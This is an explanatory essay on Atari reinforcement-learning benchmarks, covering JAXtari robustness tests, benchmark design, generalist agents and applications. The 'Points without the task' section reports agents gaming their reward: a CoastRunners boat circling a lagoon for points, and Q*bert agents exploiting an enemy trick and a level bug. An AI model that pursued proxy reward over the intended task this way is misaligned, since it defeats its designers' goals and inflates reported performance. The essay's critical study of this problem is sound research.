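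The robustness test used PPO agents trained on the same 15 ordinary games for 10 million agent steps, with three seeds. Each agent then played every available modification of its game 10 times, without further training. Performance fell in most cases, sometimes even when the game had become simpler or only the pictures had changed. A few modifications raised the score. The tests on modified games took 2 hours in total on graphics processors, compared with about 180 hours for the main training runs.

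The researchers present the results as graphs without a summary number, and there are reasons to read them cautiously. Sticky actions were off, so some of what the agents learned could have been precise timing. The researchers also treat the size of the changes, regardless of direction, as a sign of consistent collapse, but improvements and random variation increase it too. The formula divides by the agent's lead over random play, so the measure is undefined when that lead is zero. This can happen in Montezuma's Revenge, where standard agents often score no more than random play.

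### Which modifications test for shortcuts

JAXtari's modifications differ a great deal in what a lower score would mean:

| Type of change | Example | What to expect from an agent that had learned the game properly |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | All the cars in Freeway turn black | The same score |
| Simplification | The ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man stay in their cage | The same score or a higher one |
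| Greater difficulty | The paddle in Breakout is always small | Probably a lower score |
| Less information | Fog hides the upper two thirds of the screen in Beam Rider | Probably a lower score |
| New reward | Shooting and killing cost points in Seaquest | A lower score |

A zero-shot test of the change in the last row can't show whether the agent learned a shortcut. The agent's weights are fixed and it isn't told the new rules, so it keeps shooting, which was correct in the ordinary game. A person who didn't know about the penalty would also shoot at first, but could notice the falling score and stop.

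Delfosse and colleagues acknowledge that some modifications change the goal, the difficulty or the best policy. They write that researchers should distinguish between changes to appearance, rules and rewards, simplifications, and harder versions when reporting results. But their headline graphs combine results across modifications, so the overall drop in performance is weaker evidence for shortcuts than the separate results for simplifications and for changes of appearance.

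A modified game can have a reasonable label and still differ from the original in more than one way. A sample modification for Kangaroo replaces the coconuts with fireballs, which are also slightly larger. If the agent gets hit more often, the cause could be the fireballs' unfamiliar appearance or their extra width.

Agents can also fail because of what the score rewards. In Kangaroo, they often stay on the ground floor and punch monkeys, which earns points, instead of climbing to the young kangaroo. When the monkeys are removed, such an agent's score drops because it never learned to climb. It had found a good source of points that the game's programmers intended as a sideline, and had not mistaken one cue for another. In the 2024 experiments, Delfosse and colleagues corrected this with human guidance, and the guided agents then completed the level every time.

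### Is the comparison with people fair?

People bring prior knowledge to a simplified game, while the agent has seen only one version of Pong. Prior knowledge explains the gap between them, but it doesn't weaken the 2025 paper's argument that training and testing in a single environment is not enough to produce human-like intelligence. The comparison can't show that the learning algorithms are worse than a person's way of learning, because nobody has tested a person whose only experience is Pong. Delfosse and colleagues suggest using JAXtari to find out whether models with broad general knowledge cope better. Vision-language models can already play the ordinary games from the screen, though not as well as specialised agents.

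Another objection is that some of the "simplifications" may not make the games simpler. People improved on 13 of the 15 games, which suggests that the changes helped. But everyone played the original version first, so they had more practice by the time they reached the simplified one. The sample page shown before a game also names the change, which the agents had no way of knowing. People would probably have improved somewhat even if the two versions had been identical, and a control group that played the original twice would show how much. For now, the study is good evidence that the changes don't confuse people, but weaker evidence that they make the games easier.

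Any altered game also takes the agent outside its training data. LazyEnemy uses the same images as ordinary Pong, but the agent has never seen the ball near its own side while the opponent's paddle is out of its usual position. One can argue that this shouldn't matter to a policy based on the ball. That argument is convincing in Pong, because several experiments indicate that the agent relies on the opponent's paddle. It is less convincing when a car changes colour, because a network can fail on an unfamiliar shade of grey for reasons that have little to do with how it learned to cross the road.

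JAXtari allows a direct check. One of its Pong modifications keeps the displayed score at zero, which should not matter to any sensible policy. If an agent handles that change but fails when the opponent stops, the opponent's paddle is very probably the cause. If it fails at both, it is sensitive to almost any change, and calling the problem a shortcut would be misleading.

The paper's title is open to another objection, because IMPALA stayed above human level on average even in the modified games, so its drop in score doesn't show that people play better. The drop does show that IMPALA's score in the ordinary game overstates how well it will play a slightly different one, by an amount that is hard to guess in advance.

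People also keep learning during the modified game, while the agent's weights stay fixed. A fairer test would let both practise, then measure how quickly each recovers. An agent that fails at first but recovers within a few games has a much smaller problem than one that must relearn the game from scratch. Measuring recovery could also change the ranking of agents, since Farebrother and colleagues found that regularised networks needed less practice on a new flavour.

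## From a high score to a claim of general ability

A trained agent can lose much of its score when someone makes its game easier, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* found with Atari. A high score alone is therefore not enough to show that an agent is generally capable. The argument from one to the other needs four premises:

1. The score measures the task that people have in mind.
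2. The method also does well on games that its designers did not use to tune it.
3. A single trained agent has the ability, so the result is more than one algorithm training a separate agent for each game.
4. The ability is useful outside the suite.

Someone who is 80 per cent confident in each of the four premises, assuming that the earlier ones hold, should be only about 41 per cent confident (0.8⁴) that all four are true.

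### Points without the task

In the web game CoastRunners, players race boats and score by hitting targets along the course, but the game doesn't directly reward progress towards the finish. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that found a lagoon and circled there, timing its laps to hit three targets each time they reappeared, while catching fire and crashing into other boats. It scored about 20 per cent more than human players on average without finishing the race. OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark of racing ability, so by that measure the agent raced better than people.

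In the Atari game Q*bert, an agent can earn points without playing as intended. *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) describes one such agent, trained with an evolution strategy. Each round of training makes 798 randomly altered copies of a network, plays one episode with each, and combines the 50 highest-scoring copies into the next network. The agent stopped trying to complete the level and instead lured an enemy toward it. When the enemy was right beside it, the agent jumped off the pyramid and the enemy followed. The agent lost a life, but killing the enemy earned enough points for an extra life, so it could keep repeating the trick.

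Another agent found a bug after completing the first level, when it hopped about, apparently at random. The game failed to move on to the next level, the platforms blinked, and the score climbed to nearly a million. The same network scored low in 22 of its 30 test episodes, so its mean of about 263,000 is not typical of either kind of episode. The other two training runs averaged about 16,700 and 5,100. The mean over all three runs would be about 95,000, almost entirely because of the bug.

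In Kangaroo, an agent can score well without exploiting a bug, because punching monkeys earns more points in total than rescuing the joey. The agents that Delfosse and colleagues tested reached fairly high human-normalised scores without completing a level. Human guidance corrected this by adding a reward based on the distance between the mother kangaroo and her joey. The JAXtari version of the game now has a setting that deducts points for punching monkeys. Both remedies depend on someone having watched the agent play and noticed the problem.

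The agents in these games had learned well, because they found good ways to get reward. The mistake was to treat the reward as a measure of racing or rescuing. A separate record of whether the boat crossed the finish line, or whether the kangaroo reached her joey, would have exposed the mistake at once. Meta-World has such a check for every task, while most Atari papers report only points. In many games, reporting only points does little harm. In Pong, for example, it is hard to beat the opponent without returning the ball. But how well points reflect the task can't be judged from an average over 57 games and has to be checked for each game.

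### Tuning on the test games

The 2013 results of Bellemare and colleagues show why they tuned their methods on one set of games and tested them on another. They gave the same simple learning algorithm five different descriptions of the game. One of these, DISCO, removed the background from the screen, sorted the remaining objects into classes, and recorded their positions and speeds. These are some of its average scores:

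| Game | Purpose | DISCO | Best of the other four | DISCO as a share of the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | Tuning | 755 | 987 | 76% |
| Seaquest | Tuning | 422 | 665 | 63% |
| H.E.R.O. | Test | 2,720 | 6,459 | 42% |
| Boxing | Test | 12 | 44 | 27% |
| Zaxxon | Test | 70 | 3,365 | 2% |

DISCO was already the weakest of the five methods on both tuning games, but it was clearly learning. Those results alone would not have led anyone to predict its collapse on Zaxxon. Boxing is a less clear case, because three of the other four methods scored 16 or less there. Bellemare and colleagues describe a dramatic drop for DISCO on the unseen games in general.

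Many papers now tune and test on the same games, as Castro notes. Picking the best of many settings then inflates the score, even if no setting is better than the others. Suppose a researcher tries 20 equally good settings, and each measured score varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 5 points. On average, the best of the 20 scores will be about 9 points too high. Scoring the chosen setting on new runs would remove this error, but the researcher would need new games to check whether the setting works well only on the original ones.

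The same selection takes place across the whole field, even when no single paper does anything wrong. A careful team that tunes on only five games will still build on earlier methods, which became popular because they did well on the other 52. This is how exploration bonuses became so well adapted to Montezuma's Revenge.

Castro recommends keeping the two sets of games apart and comparing algorithms only on the test set. Testing BBF on the 29 games outside Atari 100k was a good example of this, although those games were already familiar to researchers. Researchers could also use games outside the usual list, since the Arcade Learning Environment now contains more than 100, according to Fu and colleagues.

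### One algorithm or one agent

DQN's 2015 scores came from 49 networks, one for each game. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, distinguishes between reusing a learning algorithm, sharing one set of trained weights across many games, and transferring a trained policy to an unfamiliar game. DQN is evidence only that an algorithm can be reused, which is all that the 2013 protocol was designed to test.

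Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalist Agent*, trained a single network called Gato on 604 tasks, including tasks from all three suites. Gato also captions images, chats and stacks blocks with a real robot arm. It learns by imitation:

1. Specialist agents learn the simulated tasks, mostly by reinforcement learning, and the researchers record them playing.
2. Software converts the images, button presses and joint movements into one long sequence of tokens, much like the text that a language model reads.
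3. A transformer with 1.2 billion parameters learns to predict the specialists' next action.
4. At test time, Gato first receives part of a successful demonstration, which shows it what the task is.

Gato scored more than half as much as the specialist agents on over 450 of the 604 tasks. It reached the average human score on 23 Atari games. On Meta-World it passed 50 per cent of the specialist's score on 44 of 45 tasks, but 90 per cent on only three. One network can therefore hold many very different skills, though other agents had to discover most of them first. The 23 Atari games include Kangaroo, in which punching monkeys earns points. Gato copied agents that had trained for points, so its score on Kangaroo may only show that it learned to punch monkeys.

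Training on many kinds of task also made Gato worse at individual ones. When Reed and colleagues trained a network of the same size on Atari alone, it beat the human average on 44 games, compared with Gato's 23. A much smaller network, trained only on recordings from Meta-World, succeeded in 96.6 per cent of attempts across all 50 tasks. Reed and colleagues kept Gato small so that it could control a robot in real time, and they expect a larger version to close some of the gap.

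To test whether Gato's training helped with new tasks, Reed and colleagues held out four tasks, then fine-tuned a smaller version of the network on a limited number of demonstrations of each. On Meta-World's assembly task, pretraining on all the data helped most, and pretraining on other Meta-World tasks was almost as good. On a foraging level in DeepMind Lab, pretraining on other DeepMind Lab levels was enough to approach the maximum reward. On the Atari game Boxing, pretraining didn't help, and a network with random starting weights seemed to do better than any pretrained one.

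The Boxing result is striking because Gato's training data included dozens of other Atari games. Reed and colleagues suspect that Boxing looks too different from everything else. This fits the design of the suites, since two Atari games may have nothing in common except the joystick, unlike two Meta-World tasks or two DeepMind Lab levels. But Boxing is only one game, and another might have given a different result.

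Later researchers have trained generalists by trial and error instead of imitation. In *One Model for All Tasks*, Pu, Niu and colleagues (2025) first trained an existing agent on eight Atari games at once. It mastered Pong, but its score on Seaquest rose and then collapsed while a growing share of the network's units stopped responding to any input. Each game changes the shared weights in a different way, and Pu and colleagues argue that the easy games' updates had overwhelmed those from the hard games. Telling the network which game it was playing sped up early learning on the simpler games but did not prevent the collapse. The most effective change was to divide parts of the network into "experts" and activate only a few for each input, so that different games could use different weights. The resulting agent, ScaleZero, learned 26 Atari games with one set of weights and performed about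 as well as agents trained on each game separately.

A model that shares weights across games doesn't necessarily get better at one game by learning another. *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026) compared one model trained to predict what happens next in 26 Atari games with models of the same size trained on one game each. The shared model predicted less accurately. But increasing its size never made it worse, and the paper suggests that the variety of games keeps it from overfitting to any one of them. On this evidence, a generalist model mostly needs enough capacity to keep what it learns about each game separate.

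Playing an unfamiliar game is the hardest of these tests, and even recent agents usually get some practice first. *MHWA* (2026) fine-tunes its agent separately on five held-out Atari games, using 5,000 steps (about five and a half minutes) of expert play for each. The agent did well on Pong and less well on Robotank. On Gravitar it averaged 310 points, a little under halfway from random play (173) to DQN (473). *NitroGen* (2026) presents a model trained on 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games. On games it had not seen, its success rate was up to 52 per cent higher than that of a model trained from scratch. This gain is relative, so a rise from 25 to 38 per cent would count as 52 per cent.

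The survey also describes an experiment in which a language model learned from hand-written programs that played two or three simple browser games, then tried the first task in each of two others. It succeeded in 26 of 30 attempts in one game and 24 of 30 in the other, while the best results from the alternatives were 19 and 12. Transfer to new games no longer looks rare, but the evidence comes mostly from agents that, unlike a standard Atari agent, have seen a wide range of games or learned from text.

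### From Atari to balloons and racing cars

Castro lists ten examples of reinforcement learning in practical use, including matching drivers to riders at Lyft, managing stock at Amazon and tuning Siemens gas turbines. The clearest link to Atari is a controller for high-altitude balloons, which a Google team including Bellemare, Machado and Castro published in 2020. The balloons can't steer, so they have to rise or sink into a wind blowing the right way. The controller used a descendant of DQN that predicts a range of possible returns instead of only the average, an idea researchers had developed largely on Atari games.

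The team kept the method of estimating value but had to redefine the states, actions, rewards and transitions of the Markov decision process. Wind measurements and forecasts replaced the screen image, and the actions became going up, going down and staying level. The researchers also designed a reward for staying near a target location and built a simulator with realistic winds for training.

Sony's racing agent, GT Sophy, is another of Castro's examples. It also predicts a range of returns, but its developers combined this with a different algorithm that can output continuous steering. They gave it the car's motion and the shape of the track ahead instead of images, and penalised collisions so that it would race fairly. Lyft's team likewise reported needing a great deal of engineering, a realistic simulator and people experienced in reinforcement learning. Castro writes that most, if not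 all, of these successes took a team of experts, and agrees with Sutton and Barto's 1998 textbook that applications require "as much art as science".

These cases show that ideas tested on Atari can be useful elsewhere, but they don't support the claim that an agent with a high Atari score would be, since no network trained on Atari was used to control a balloon. They also include only successes, so they don't show how many methods did well on Atari and then failed in practice. A better test would rank several algorithms on Atari and check whether the ranking holds on an outside problem, much as robotics researchers compare success rates in simulation and in reality. Researchers could run this test with the public version of the balloon simulator.

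### What is a saturated benchmark good for?

Many researchers now consider Atari saturated, meaning its scores no longer separate better methods from worse ones. Castro accepts that gains have become hard to find, and that someone who only wants an agent to play Atari well may have little left to do. But Castro argues for keeping the games because academic benchmarks exist to advance science. Researchers and reviewers know these games well, so they can judge an unexpected result more easily than in, say, balloon control. The games are also varied and easy to extend. Other researchers have added hidden observations, a second player and continuous joystick movements while keeping the familiar games. Most importantly, outside designers made the games, which protects against experimenters' bias.

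Using other people's games guards against experimenters who favour their own methods, but it doesn't ensure that the score measures what the experimenter wants to know. Castro says that independently made games also help to avoid faulty reward functions, and cites OpenAI's article on CoastRunners. But the score in CoastRunners, like the one in Kangaroo, was meant for human players.

Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, are more doubtful about benchmarks. They surveyed 144 experimental papers on reinforcement learning from a leading 2022 conference and found that 91 per cent compared performance on benchmarks, while 35 per cent included an experiment on how an algorithm works. They argue that a benchmark shows which algorithm performed best but not why, and that ranking algorithms reliably takes too much computation.

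To measure how many runs a reliable comparison needs, researchers ran eight standard algorithms on 14 small environments, about 334,000 times for each combination. They treated these results as the truth, then drew samples of the size that a real study might have. With equal weight on each environment, the usual bootstrap intervals were not reliable until there were about 100 runs per combination. Finding the best algorithm could take hundreds or thousands of runs if the leading ones were close. Five runs of the full Atari set take over 1,000 days on one graphics processor, so 100 runs would take more than 50 years.

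The figure of 100 runs may be too high for Atari. Agarwal and colleagues found that confidence intervals for the interquartile mean were about right with 10 runs on each of 26 games. Jordan and colleagues used the ordinary mean and fewer environments, and required the intervals for all eight algorithms to be correct at once. They therefore set each interval at about 99.95 per cent instead of 95, and a handful of runs gives very little information about such extremes. Their broader point still holds for the many papers with only three or five runs.

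Jordan and colleagues would rather see more of what they call scientific testing, and they give an example with exploration methods. They built a grid of four rooms with a small reward 10 steps from the start and a larger one 17 steps away. The grid is simple enough to calculate the best achievable value of every square, so they could measure how close each method came to those values across the whole grid, including squares the agent rarely visits. Methods that restart the agent in seldom-visited places improved its behaviour over a larger area than ordinary learning did. No method came close to the best values, an unexpected result that gave the researchers a new question to study.

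Both papers argue for fewer contests and more explanation, and Castro cites Jordan and colleagues with approval. Jordan and colleagues still see a use for benchmarks as a final check that an idea works outside a controlled experiment. The papers differ on where to look for explanations. Jordan and colleagues start with a small environment built for the question, while Castro would study the familiar games one by one. In a small environment, researchers can remove distractions and calculate the right answer, which is impossible in Seaquest, but they may also design the environment to suit their hypothesis. It seems best to find the mechanism in a small environment and then predict which Atari games it should affect. Neither paper gives much reason to object to this approach, which tests the explanation on games the researchers didn't design and doesn't require a ranking.

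Whether Atari is saturated depends on what it is used for. Pong scores no longer distinguish between good agents, but standard algorithms still do badly on Montezuma's Revenge. The average score across all games can stop rising while individual games remain informative. Researchers also still build on the old suites. *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses MMBench, a collection of 200 tasks that includes Meta-World and a version of Atari with continuous actions. *Can we hop in general?* (2024) asks the field to work out what its benchmarks represent, which is a more useful question than whether scores can still rise.

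### A low score from a general-purpose model

An Atari score does not measure general ability, since a small network that can play only one game can outscore a much more general model. The models tested by Fu and colleagues usually lost at Atari to such networks, even though a modern general-purpose model may be able to work on a piece of software for a day.

A low score is still good evidence against some claims. If a company said that its model could do anything a person can learn in a few minutes, a fair test in which the model failed to learn one simple game would refute the claim. Fairness is hard to establish because scores depend on the harness. Scores also go out of date quickly. A low score is much weaker evidence about what else the model can do. A model that can't follow a ball across a small image may still be able to find a fault in a program, because the two tasks have little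 in common.

A model that writes software well should also be able to get a high score by writing a program that trains DQN, since such programs are short and widely available, then running it for a few days and letting the trained network play. This counts if the test is meant to show whether the model can get the game played well, just as the agents that beat Minecraft by writing programs did achieve their goal, but not if it is meant to show whether the model itself can watch a moving scene and react. A company choosing a model to write software can reasonably ignore its Breakout score, but one that wants a model to guide a robot by camera should treat a low score as a warning and then test the model on the robot.
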